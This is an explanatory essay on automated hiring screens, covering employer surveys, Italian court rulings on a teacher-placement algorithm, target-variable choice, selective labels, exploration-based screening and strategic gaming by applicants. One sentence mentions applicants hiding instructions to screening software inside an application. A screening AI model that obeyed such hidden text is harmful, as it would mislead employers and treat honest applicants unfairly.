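Correlation between the ten filters nearly doubles the number of capable people who pass them all, but it concentrates the rejections on unconventional applicants, of whom only about one in 230 gets through. An employer who checked only the total would think that correlated filters treat applicants better.

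Filters also remove unsuitable applicants, but this benefit shrinks with each filter added. Suppose there are 100 capable and 400 unsuitable applicants, and each filter independently passes 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Five filters leave 59 capable people and about 12 unsuitable ones. Another five remove those 12, but also 24 of the capable people. From the seventh filter onwards, each one rejects more capable applicants than unsuitable ones. An employer with a single vacancy may not care, because 35 capable people are still left, so the harm falls mainly on the 65 who were rejected.

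### What employers believe about their filters

The best-known evidence of wrongful exclusion comes from *Hidden Workers*. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in early 2020, and 8,720 workers in the same countries a few months later. Roughly half of the workers were "hidden" at the time, meaning they were unemployed for a long time, working part-time but able to do more, or outside the workforce but able to work in the right circumstances. The others had once been hidden but had since found full-time work.

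Among the employers who used recruitment software, 94% thought their hiring system "always", "often" or "sometimes" filtered out middle-skill candidates who could do the job but did not match the exact criteria, and 88% thought the same for high-skill candidates. These figures record employers' beliefs, and nobody measured how many good candidates the systems rejected. Even an employer with an excellent system could truthfully have answered "sometimes", since almost any filter makes occasional mistakes. To measure the error rate, an employer would have to let through some applicants who failed the filter and see how they performed.

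According to the report, 48% of employers filling middle-skill jobs filtered out candidates with a gap of more than six months in their employment. The software has no information about why someone stopped working, so it rejects people who stopped because of a difficult pregnancy, a sick spouse or a military family's move along with people who lacked interest in work. Employers told the researchers that they expected people with recent experience to have better skills. That may be true on average, but the filter rejects everyone with a long gap, including those who have the skills.

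The 48% is a share of only the firms whose software ranked or filtered candidates, since only they were asked this question. About 63% of all the employers surveyed used recruitment software, and 94% of those used it to rank or filter middle-skill candidates, so roughly 28% of all the employers used the gap filter.

Another of the report's findings suggests that many written requirements do not work as knockout filters. Some 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skill hires had met every requirement in the advertisement. Software that rejected everyone who missed a requirement would have screened out the other hires. Either recruiters treated many of the requirements as preferences, or those people were hired another way.

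The report's estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States includes 17 million part-timers and depends on a model of how many people would move into full-time work if obstacles such as caring duties disappeared, so it is not a count of people whom software rejected. The narrowest version of the estimate was 12.3 million. Workers who described themselves as long-term unemployed had applied for an average of 44.2 jobs in five years and received 1.2 full-time offers, but these figures don't separate the effect of filters from that of recruiters' decisions or competition from other applicants.

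Fuller and colleagues recommend that employers replace "negative" filters, which exclude people for lacking a degree, for example, with "affirmative" ones that look for the skills a job needs. This helps when it leads the employer to choose a condition closer to the work. Rewording the same condition has no effect, because "must have a degree" and "reject if no degree" exclude the same people.

### How common automatic rejection is

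Newer evidence suggests that software rejects fewer people outright than job seekers often hear. Enhancv, a company that sells career tools, interviewed 25 US recruiters for *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026). According to BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants*, 23 of the 25 said their applicant tracking systems did not automatically reject résumés for content or formatting. The other two had set up automatic rejection for a poor match or missing skills. Recruiters mostly blamed the high number of applications.

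This evidence is weak because a résumé company has a commercial interest in the subject, and recruiters may not know every setting in their software or may not want to admit to one. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share of systems that reject on content could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

The headline also leaves out knockout questions, which all the recruiters used. ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026) describes them as limited to absolute requirements, such as permission to work in the country. Such questions can still exclude many applicants. One healthcare recruiter, quoted by the trade site Onrec, said they removed about 30% of applicants for technical roles. Rejecting someone who cannot legally do the job is not an error, so the number of mistakes depends on how many of these requirements really are absolute.

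Ranking can have the same effect as a filter without anyone setting a rule. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), a guide for job seekers, distinguishes applications explicitly rejected by a knockout question from those that nobody opens. If a recruiter reads the top 50 of 400 ranked applications and then fills the post, the other 350 applicants were excluded by an unwritten cut-off, even though the system rejected none of them.

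### Italy's teacher-assignment algorithm

Private employers seldom have to explain their filters, but Italy's education ministry had to defend its software in court. The ministry had used it to place teachers around the country in a 2015 hiring plan and a 2016 round of transfers.

A 2015 law set the rules for the hiring plan. Each teacher ranked all the country's provinces and said whether they preferred ordinary posts or posts supporting pupils with special needs. The ministry was to go down each teacher's list, offering the preferred type of post first in each province. It filled the posts in phases. Phase B covered existing vacancies, and phase C covered additional posts for extra teaching and short absences.

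Some upper-secondary teachers on the lists for Bari got jobs in phase B. They complained that the software had sent them to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, teachers ranked below them got phase C posts in their home province and chosen subject.

The division into phases could produce this result even if the software worked perfectly. Suppose Anna ranks above Bruno, both want Bari, and the only vacancy in phase B is in Milan. Anna gets the Milan post. A post in Bari then opens in phase C, but Anna already has a job, so Bruno gets it. Every assignment is consistent with the teachers' preferences, yet Anna would have done better with a lower rank. That would be a specification failure, because nobody wrote a rule to compare the phases. This is only a possible explanation, since the ministry never showed how the software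 reached its results.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled for the teachers in *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges found that it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. They also found the outcomes illogical and apparently contrary to the preference rule in the law. In 2017 the court had ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts, and by the 2018–19 school year the teachers were back in upper-secondary schools. The judges took this as indirect confirmation that the original postings had been wrong.

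The judges encouraged automation for large, repetitive procedures based on objective facts, because it saves time and prevents officials from deciding carelessly or maliciously. This is similar to Schauer's defence of rules. But they added that, since a computer has no discretion, the rule must provide a reasonable answer for every possible case, even the most improbable. Hart thought lawmakers could not write such a rule, and the difficulty of writing a complete contract suggests that programmers cannot either. The court also called for constant testing and updating, which is more realistic.

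In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), the same court, the Consiglio di Stato, ruled on the 2016 transfers. Teachers hired in phase C said the software had moved them to distant provinces even though their preferred provinces had vacancies. The ministry replied that the algorithm merely put its instructions into mathematical form. The judges said the ministry had assumed this without proving it, which would have required explaining what instructions it gave and how the software carried them out. They found the lack of transparency enough to condemn the method, whereas teachers in the earlier case had proved particular breaches of the law.

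The ministry had kept the transfer algorithm secret from the start. Its refusal in September 2016 to give access to the algorithm was the subject of a case before TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome. In another case about the transfers, *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), the same court explained that without stated reasons, neither the person affected nor a judge can follow how an authority reached its decision.

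Secrecy also makes it hard to tell what went wrong. The software may have been faulty. An official of the Gilda teachers' union, citing an expert review, claimed in the local newspaper Molise Tabloid that the algorithm could not have worked properly. He asked why parts of the code were missing and why the ministry had used two programming languages. But the union was campaigning against the ministry, and using two languages is not in itself a mistake.

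Some of the disputed results may have been what the rule-makers intended. Unid Professional's *Procedura mobilità docenti* reports that Italy's Court of Cassation ruled it constitutional to assign teaching posts by a criterion other than merit score. A lower-scoring teacher getting a better post therefore does not prove that there was an error.

One fault clearly lay in the written rules, and even flawless code would have reproduced it. Special-needs teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years, and the ministry made no exception for the 2016 transfers, so they could not apply for ordinary posts. The law did waive a separate three-year restriction for some other teachers. The Consiglio di Stato upheld a lower court's finding that this was unequal treatment.

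### An age limit applied as written

In the iTutorGroup case, the alleged problem was the instruction itself. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued the company in 2022. According to the EEOC's press release (2023), the suit alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

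The evidence was unusually simple. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the complaint described a woman who applied with her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Italy's teachers could not run such a test, because they could not resubmit their preferences and see what changed. The test also helps little when age may affect a score only through other facts, as the plaintiffs allege in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over screening software.

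iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000, so no court decided whether they were true. If they were, the instruction itself was illegal, and this was intended harm, like the Saturday rule aimed at people who observe the sabbath, and not a specification failure. The settlement removed the information the rule needed. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* records, the company may not ask for an applicant's date of birth before making a job offer. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but if it starts again it must invite the people it allegedly rejected for their age to an interview.

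## Choosing what a hiring model should predict

An employer who trains a hiring model must choose the outcome it should predict, called the *target variable*. The fitting procedure then settles details that the employer would have to state in a knockout filter, such as the condition for rejection. The employer's records must already contain the target variable, as a number or a category, for many past employees or applicants. No record directly measures whether someone is a good employee, so somebody has to choose a stand-in.

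In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) list the choice of what to predict among the ways a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. People largely agree about which emails are spam, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a good employee is someone who sells a lot or someone who is never late. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains how choosing punctuality could lead to discrimination. Poorer employees may live further from a city-centre workplace and arrive late more often because of traffic or unreliable public transport. If people from immigrant backgrounds are poorer on average, the model will give them lower scores even when they do better than their colleagues in other respects.

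*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes three ways a target can disadvantage a group. The quality being predicted may be less common in that group, as in the punctuality example. The records may measure it less accurately for that group. Or the available data may predict it less well for that group, so that the model makes more mistakes about its members. Sometimes the employer could have avoided the harm by choosing another target that served the business just as well.

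Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The *screener* scores each applicant, and the *trainer* uses past data to build the screener that does best on a chosen outcome. They call algorithms "exceedingly sensitive" to the choice of outcome.

### Four common targets

*Tenure*, the length of time an employee stays, is easy to record, and it matters to a retailer that has to recruit and train a replacement whenever someone leaves. But it does not measure how well people work or why they leave. An employee who leaves after a year for a better job counts the same as one the retailer dismissed after a year, and one who stays because nobody else will hire her counts as a success. Selecting for tenure serves the employer's interest in low turnover, which may conflict with the interests of workers who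 would do better by moving on.

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC about Evolv, which built a tool to predict staff turnover. Evolv found that one of the best predictors was the distance between an employee's home and workplace. Because of residential segregation, this distance can be closely related to race, and Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Evolv kept turnover as the target, so any other fact correlated with a long commute could still lower an applicant's score.

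*Sales* are closer to what a shop wants from its staff. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants personable salespeople but cannot say how to measure that quality, and so chooses the applicants with the highest predicted sales. Sales figures leave out the help employees give each other and include sales to customers who did not need the product. High sales benefit the owner and any employee on commission, but they benefit customers only when the purchases are also good for them.

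*Supervisors' ratings* can cover teamwork, judgement and other qualities that sales figures don't measure. They also reflect whom the supervisor likes and the supervisor's interest in having staff who are easy to manage. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that performance reviews are often discriminatory. For some groups, reviews are too low on average and less reliable as a guide to an employee's quality.

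Suppose a supervisor gives older employees 3 out of 5 for work that would earn younger ones a 4. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly will score older applicants a point too low, and a test against new ratings from the same supervisor will show no errors. As Passi and Barocas point out, when the training and test data share a fault, nobody can tell from the data when the model is wrong. Ratings of potential, which some employers use for promotions, are even harder to check because they concern work the person has not yet done.

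A vendor has far more data to train on if its model predicts past hiring decisions, which exist for every applicant, rather than tenure, sales or ratings, which exist only for people who got the job. Li, Raymond and Bergman note in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020) that one common approach is to predict whether a recruiter would choose an applicant for interview. This target suits recruiters who want a tool that makes the same choices they would, but it omits everything that happened after the decision.

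### How one team settled on a target

In practice, people may not compare targets this way. Passi and Barocas studied how people choose them over six months in 2017, when one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. The project they describe concerned car loans, not hiring. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

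The staff first had to decide what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and then defined one more narrowly as a person whom that dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved for financing, so the data scientists said they could not predict dealers' decisions.

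The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which different suppliers divided at different points. Market research indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team took the business analysts' suggestion to simplify the target to whether someone's score was above or below 500.

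This target failed in practice because many leads fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the threshold, and there the best model was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help, and the team decided against buying commercial data whose value it could not check in advance. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each substitution seemed small, but the last target would have treated people quite differently from the first. Matching people with the dealers most likely to finance them would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer. Dividing them at a credit score of 500 could have excluded everyone below that line, including people like those some dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have reproduced the dealers' existing biases. They report that the team did not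 explicitly debate the ethics of either version. Cost, available data and business needs had much more influence on the choice of target.

One project cannot show how often this happens, and hiring teams may be more alert to fairness because discrimination law applies to them directly. But they too can predict only what somebody has recorded. A retailer that wants staff who are good with customers might consider predicting customer ratings but settle for sales per shift because few of its shops collect ratings.

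Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in having to choose a target explicitly. Outsiders can rarely establish why a manager preferred one salesperson to another, and the manager may not know either. With a trained model, a court can ask which outcome the developer chose and whether the choice was reasonable. This works only if the developer keeps the data and the design records, which Kleinberg and colleagues want regulation to require. Outside firms often develop these models, as Raghavan and Kim (2026) note in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, so employers may not hold the records. CarCorp's records would also need to cover more than the final target, because the entry "credit score above 500" doesn't show that the company had set out to predict something else.

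### When accurate predictions lead to bad decisions

Suppose a retailer has one sales vacancy and four applicants. It can predict perfectly how long each would stay and how much profit their sales would bring in each month. Hiring and training a replacement for someone who leaves costs £6,000. The last column of the table spreads this cost over the person's months in the job and subtracts it from the monthly profit.

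| Applicant | Months in the job (rank) | Monthly profit on sales (rank) | Monthly profit after replacement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40 (1st) | £800 (4th) | £650 |
| Joel | 30 (2nd) | £1,200 (3rd) | £1,000 |
| Kate | 20 (3rd) | £1,900 (2nd) | £1,600 |
| Imran | 12 (4th) | £2,000 (1st) | £1,500 |

The two targets put the applicants in opposite orders. A tenure model ranks Rosa first, though she is worth the least to the retailer, and a sales model ranks Imran first, though he is worth slightly less than Kate. The sales target would give the right answer if replacing an employee cost less than £3,000. The tenure target would give the right answer only if replacing one cost more than £48,000, and the retailer would then lose money on all four applicants.

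These predictions contain no errors, so a more accurate model would not help. The problem is *omitted-payoff bias*, which arises when someone bases a decision on a predicted outcome but also cares about things the outcome leaves out. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues note in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) that the term also covers problems with the prediction itself, such as when the model lacks information that a person has.

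Omitted payoffs also distort comparisons between models and people. If the retailer judged its recruiter by tenure, hiring Kate over Rosa would look like a loss of 20 months' service, even though it gained the retailer £950 a month. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined experiments on how people use predictive models to make decisions, and found that only a small fraction looked at problems with the target.

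The retailer could train a model to predict the last column instead. That would be better, but the column does not measure how Imran gets his sales. If he pressures customers and some never come back, the loss will not appear in his figures.

Other bad scores come from unreliable measurement rather than the choice of target. In 2022, Rhea and colleagues published an audit of two products that predict job applicants' personalities, and found that the scores changed with irrelevant features such as file format. File format doesn't affect personality, so if the same résumé gets different scores in two formats, at least one score must be wrong. Personality may or may not be a sensible basis for hiring, but choosing a better target would not make an unstable score reliable. An employer can detect this fault by submitting the same résumé in two formats. The tenure model would pass that test, because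 it would rank Rosa first every time.

### Models that imitate recruiters

A model trained on past hiring decisions reproduces the criteria behind them, including ones the employer would never have put in writing. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst gave the example of an employer who had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions could discriminate against women or Black applicants.

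In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had far more applicants than places and developed a computer program to help sort them. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program's training data were admission files from earlier years, when people had selected the students. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the earlier selectors apparently had. A 1988 article in the *British Medical Journal* said that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

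The program met its target, because it chose the kind of applicants that the selectors would have chosen. But the school presumably wanted applicants who would make good doctors, and the selectors' past decisions were a poor guide to that. The program's harm to women was therefore a specification failure, though any selectors who had deliberately turned women away had intended that harm.

Amazon's résumé tool, which marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", had also learned from past choices. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped it. Li and colleagues write that people criticised Amazon for using the tool, but that criticism does not establish that any woman lost a job because of it. The case is good evidence that a model can learn such a preference, but it is weak evidence of how much harm resulted. Removing the word "women's" would not have changed what the tool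 was trained to predict, and other words that are more common on women's résumés could have had the same effect.

Accuracy can be a misleading way to judge hiring models. Li and colleagues built an imitation model for comparison, training it on a large company's records to predict which applicants the recruiters would interview. Given one applicant who got an interview and one who did not, it ranked the right one higher 77% of the time. A second model predicted which interviewees the company would hire, and it ranked a hired interviewee above one who was not hired 64% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first model as more accurate, even though its scores did not help predict which interviewees would be hired. If anything, interviewees with higher scores were slightly less likely to be hired.

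A model that imitates recruiters is more consistent than they are, because fatigue and haste don't affect how it scores the last résumé of the day. This helps only if the recruiters' usual criteria are sound.

### Selective labels

Predicting performance instead of recruiters' decisions creates another problem, because the retailer knows how long its employees stayed and what they sold but has no such data on the applicants it rejected. Researchers call these outcomes *selective labels* because they exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through.

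If the shop has never hired anyone with a long gap in employment, its records cannot show whether such people do well. A developer can assume that these applicants would perform like the employees they otherwise resemble. Li and colleagues say another common approach is to count every applicant who was not interviewed as someone the company would not have hired, which assumes that the recruiter was right not to interview them. They cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that models trained this way, or to imitate recruiters, tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

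Selective labels make underrating a group of applicants a much more persistent mistake than overrating one. The employer will hire some members of an overrated group and see the disappointing results, but it will hire few or none from an underrated group and may never discover the mistake.

A few successful hires may not be enough to correct the model. Barocas and Selbst describe a workplace where a few older employees excel but have different credentials from the many younger employees who also do well. A model trained on all of them will give more weight to the qualities of the younger group.

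The usual checks on a model do not reveal the problem because developers run them on records from the same selected group. Fawkes and colleagues add that selection can begin before anyone applies. If women don't apply to a firm because they know it is unlikely to hire them, comparing its hires with its applicants can make the firm look fair.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li and colleagues treat hiring as a *bandit problem*, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far, which is exploitation, or try the others to find out what they pay, which is exploration. An ordinary hiring model only exploits. Their alternative also explores, by giving each applicant the score

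score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The prediction is based on the results of past interviews. The second term is a bonus for applicants whose chances are hard to estimate from the data. It is larger for people whose education, work history or other characteristics are far from average, especially on characteristics that vary little in the training data. With a multiplier of 1.96, the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

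Suppose, as a simplified example, that a firm has hired 100 of the 200 business graduates it interviewed and 3 of the 8 theatre graduates. An ordinary model ranks business graduates higher, at 50% against 37.5%. If the algorithm adds 1.96 standard errors to each rate to account for uncertainty, business graduates score 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57 and theatre graduates score 0.375 + 0.335 = 0.71, so it recommends interviewing theatre graduates. If the firm continues to hire three in eight of them, their score will fall below 0.57 after about 16 more interviews, and the algorithm will return to recommending business graduates. If the theatre graduates turn out better than expected, it will keep recommending them.

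The study, which Li and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, uses 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers trained an ordinary model and the exploring one on interviews from 2016 and 2017. They then had each model choose as many applicants from 2018 and 2019 as the recruiters had. They retrained the ordinary model after every 100 applicants, which made it a stronger comparison than the models many employers would have, because firms commonly train a model once and leave it unchanged.

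| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Both models chose people whom the company was much more likely to hire, but the ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share to less than half of the share among the recruiters' choices, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Nobody had instructed the exploring model to increase diversity, but it treated race and ethnicity as characteristics that could make an applicant unusual, which explained part of the increase. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share.

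Exploration led to an estimated loss of about five hires per 100 interviews, since some applicants are unusual in ways that make them unsuited to the job. The gap had closed by the end of the period. In a simulation where the quality of Black applicants rose steadily, both models eventually responded, but the ordinary one took much longer because it seldom selected Black applicants and so had few results to learn from.

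The hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates because the models chose many people whom the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues are testing a remedy for selective labels on data that has selective labels itself, and they approach this problem in three ways.

The first comparison used only applicants who had been interviewed, because their outcomes were known. Where the two models favoured different people, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the ordinary model's choices and 5% to 8% of the imitation model's. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, because their most useful work may have been rejecting the worst applicants before interviews.

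To include all applicants, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees of types that recruiters rarely chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of some type, that person stood for all 20. The hiring rates in the table come from this method. The method works only if the interviewed applicant was no better than the other 19 in ways the data do not show. This assumption is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

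They could also test this assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Applicants who passed a strict recruiter did no better at interview than those who passed a lenient one, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting quality missing from the data. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

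These checks support the claim that the models chose better than the recruiters, but they provide less evidence about how exploration would work over several years. Li and colleagues could update a model only with the results of interviews that had taken place. If a model chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed 5 of them, the model learned from only those 5. Its estimates would then stay uncertain for longer, so it would keep choosing theatre graduates. If those 5 were exceptionally good, it would also overestimate the rest. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months they studied, so they turned to simulations. A company could find out more by letting a model choose some of its interviewees.

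Exploration does not improve the target. Both models predict whether the company would hire an applicant and whether the applicant would accept, so their predictions reflect the preferences of the interviewers who made the final choice. They also give lower scores to applicants who are likely to get a better offer elsewhere. The pattern was similar when the researchers predicted job offers instead, and the Black and Hispanic share was under 2% for the ordinary model and about 15% for the exploring model.

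The recruiters may also have been pursuing an omitted payoff. If they were looking for a few outstanding employees, hires per interview would be a poor measure of their success. Li and colleagues found no sign of this in later performance ratings and promotions. The people recruiters tended to favour did, if anything, slightly worse. But the company had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

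## How applicants adapt to automated screening

Most people in a hiring model's training records applied without knowing what the model would reward. Applicants who do know can change what they submit, much as employees adjust their work to a quota. The patterns in the records may then no longer hold, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game. In its opening example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

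In the hiring version of the game, the employer moves first by committing to a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. The applicant knows the rule and can put effort or money into changing her application, but wants to spend no more than passing is worth to her. The employer wants to accept the people whose original applications deserved it. Because it moves first, it can choose a rule that allows for how applicants will respond. Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

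### Padding and the pass mark

Suppose that passing a résumé filter is worth 1 to an applicant, and that each keyword she adds takes away 0.25 because of the time involved and the risk of an awkward question later. If she is three keywords short, adding them takes away 0.75 and leaves her 0.25 ahead. If she is four short, she would only break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that she then leaves her résumé alone.

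The employer wants people whose original résumés contain at least 10 of the keywords. If it sets the pass mark at 10, everyone who started with 7 or more will get through. If it raises the mark to 13, applicants with 10, 11 or 12 will add what they need, while those with 9 or fewer will not bother. The filter then passes exactly the people the employer wanted, though some have padded their résumés.

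The right pass mark depends on how much padding costs:

| Cost of each added keyword | Most keywords worth adding | Fewest original keywords that can pass a mark of 13 | Mark that selects applicants who started with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 4 | 19 |

No pass mark works if padding costs nothing. When the cost varies between applicants, no single mark is right for everyone. With a mark of 13, an applicant who started with 10 keywords fails if each extra one costs her 0.50, perhaps because she is writing in a second language. An applicant who started with 4 passes if a writing tool has cut the cost to 0.10. Raising the mark also harms honest applicants. Someone with 10 keywords must now spend 0.75 to pass, although she deserved to pass without padding, and the filter rejects her if she doesn't know about the rule or refuses to pad.

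Hardt and colleagues prove that an employer can find a nearly optimal rule from past examples if the money or effort needed to change an application depends only on a value attached to the old version and a value attached to the new one. The method tries different pass marks, allows for how applicants would respond to each, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Without that condition, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a convenient test case because nobody wants spammers to succeed. It beat a standard classifier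 when there was even a little gaming, including when their estimate of the money or effort spammers needed was somewhat wrong.

The model's assumption that the original application is accurate often fails in hiring. An applicant who wrote "worked the tills" when the filter searched for "point of sale" makes her résumé more informative by adding the keyword. Raising the pass mark would discount her correction as if it were padding. At the other extreme, an applicant might hide instructions to the screening software in her application, hoping to change its decision without changing her qualifications.

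### Rewarding improvement instead of appearance

Some responses to a rule are what an employer would want. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a candidate who can prepare for a job interview by learning material that would help her do the job or by memorising answers she finds online. The employer sees how well she answers but not how she prepared.

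In their model, whether a scoring rule can encourage real learning depends on the other ways an applicant could raise the scores. Let κ be the smallest total amount of effort, of any kind, that raises every measured score by at least as much as one hour of learning does. κ is at most 1, because the applicant can always spend the hour learning. If κ is below 1, shortcuts raise the scores at least as much with less effort, and no rule that rewards higher scores can get the applicant to learn. If κ equals 1, at least one weighted scorecard can get the applicant to learn.

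Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same arithmetic applies to a retailer that scores applicants on a product test and a simulated customer call. Suppose that an hour spent learning about the products adds 2 points to each score. An hour of memorising leaked answers adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of rehearsing a script adds 3 points to the call alone. To match one hour of learning by shortcuts, an applicant needs

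2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours

so learning is the cheaper way to raise both scores, although it is the slower way to raise either one. The retailer still has to choose suitable weights. If the points build up at a steady rate, learning pays best when the test carries between a third and two-thirds of the total weight. At 80%, an applicant does better to memorise the answers. If each shortcut added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8, and no choice of weights would help.

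If the retailer used only the test, 40 minutes of memorising would raise an applicant's score as much as an hour of learning, so it needs the call score as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gave reasons to weaken an incentive when a measure leaves something out. Kleinberg and Raghavan identify a case where adding a second measure helps, because genuine effort raises both scores while each shortcut raises only one. A keyword filter on its own is far from meeting the condition, since learning a skill can take months and typing its name takes seconds.

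The result assumes that the employer knows how effort turns into scores, which few employers could claim. It also assumes that applicants know the rule and put all their effort into raising their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the last two assumptions. It studies pass-or-fail rules that applicants may only partly understand, where they aim for a reasonably high chance of passing. This is closer to a knockout filter, where applicants have no reason to do more than pass. Kleinberg and Raghavan reject secrecy as a solution partly because it favours insiders who know how the system works.

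### Tailored proposals before and after ChatGPT

The keyword example worked only because padding had a drawback. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence applied the same idea to job markets: employers can use a signal to identify able applicants if able people can send it more easily than others. A cover letter written for one job could be such a signal because it took effort that an unsuitable applicant might not think worthwhile, but large language models can now write one in seconds.

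In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this affected Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They used records of about 61,000 coding jobs, each with a budget of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications made between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared applications before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The platform added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

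The researchers had a language model grade how well a large sample of the proposals fitted the job, using nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. Scores ran from 0 to 18, with questions about tailoring counting double. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

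In the earlier period, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for about $26 less. Employers had some reason to value tailoring, because when the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

After ChatGPT, this pattern weakened or disappeared. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period, and the AI-written proposals that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. A one standard deviation increase in score was now worth about $15 to employers. A proposal's score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job with five stars, although the time spent on it still did. Employers could not see that time,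 and they still gave some weight to tailoring even though they could no longer learn much from it.

These results come from a comparison over time, and other things also changed. For example, the average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29. But the same workers' scores jumped when the platform introduced its tool, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the tool. The ratings are also subject to the selective labels problem, because they exist only for workers who were hired.

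The employers on Freelancer.com read the proposals themselves, and the platform's ranking ignored the text. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, these employers began to give less weight to how well a proposal was tailored to the job. A screening model trained on applications from before 2022 would have kept giving tailored letters higher scores until somebody retrained it.

*Making Talk Cheap* is best known for its simulated estimate of who loses. Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals from the market. Workers could compete only on price, and employers had to judge ability from visible facts such as a worker's country and reputation on the site. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

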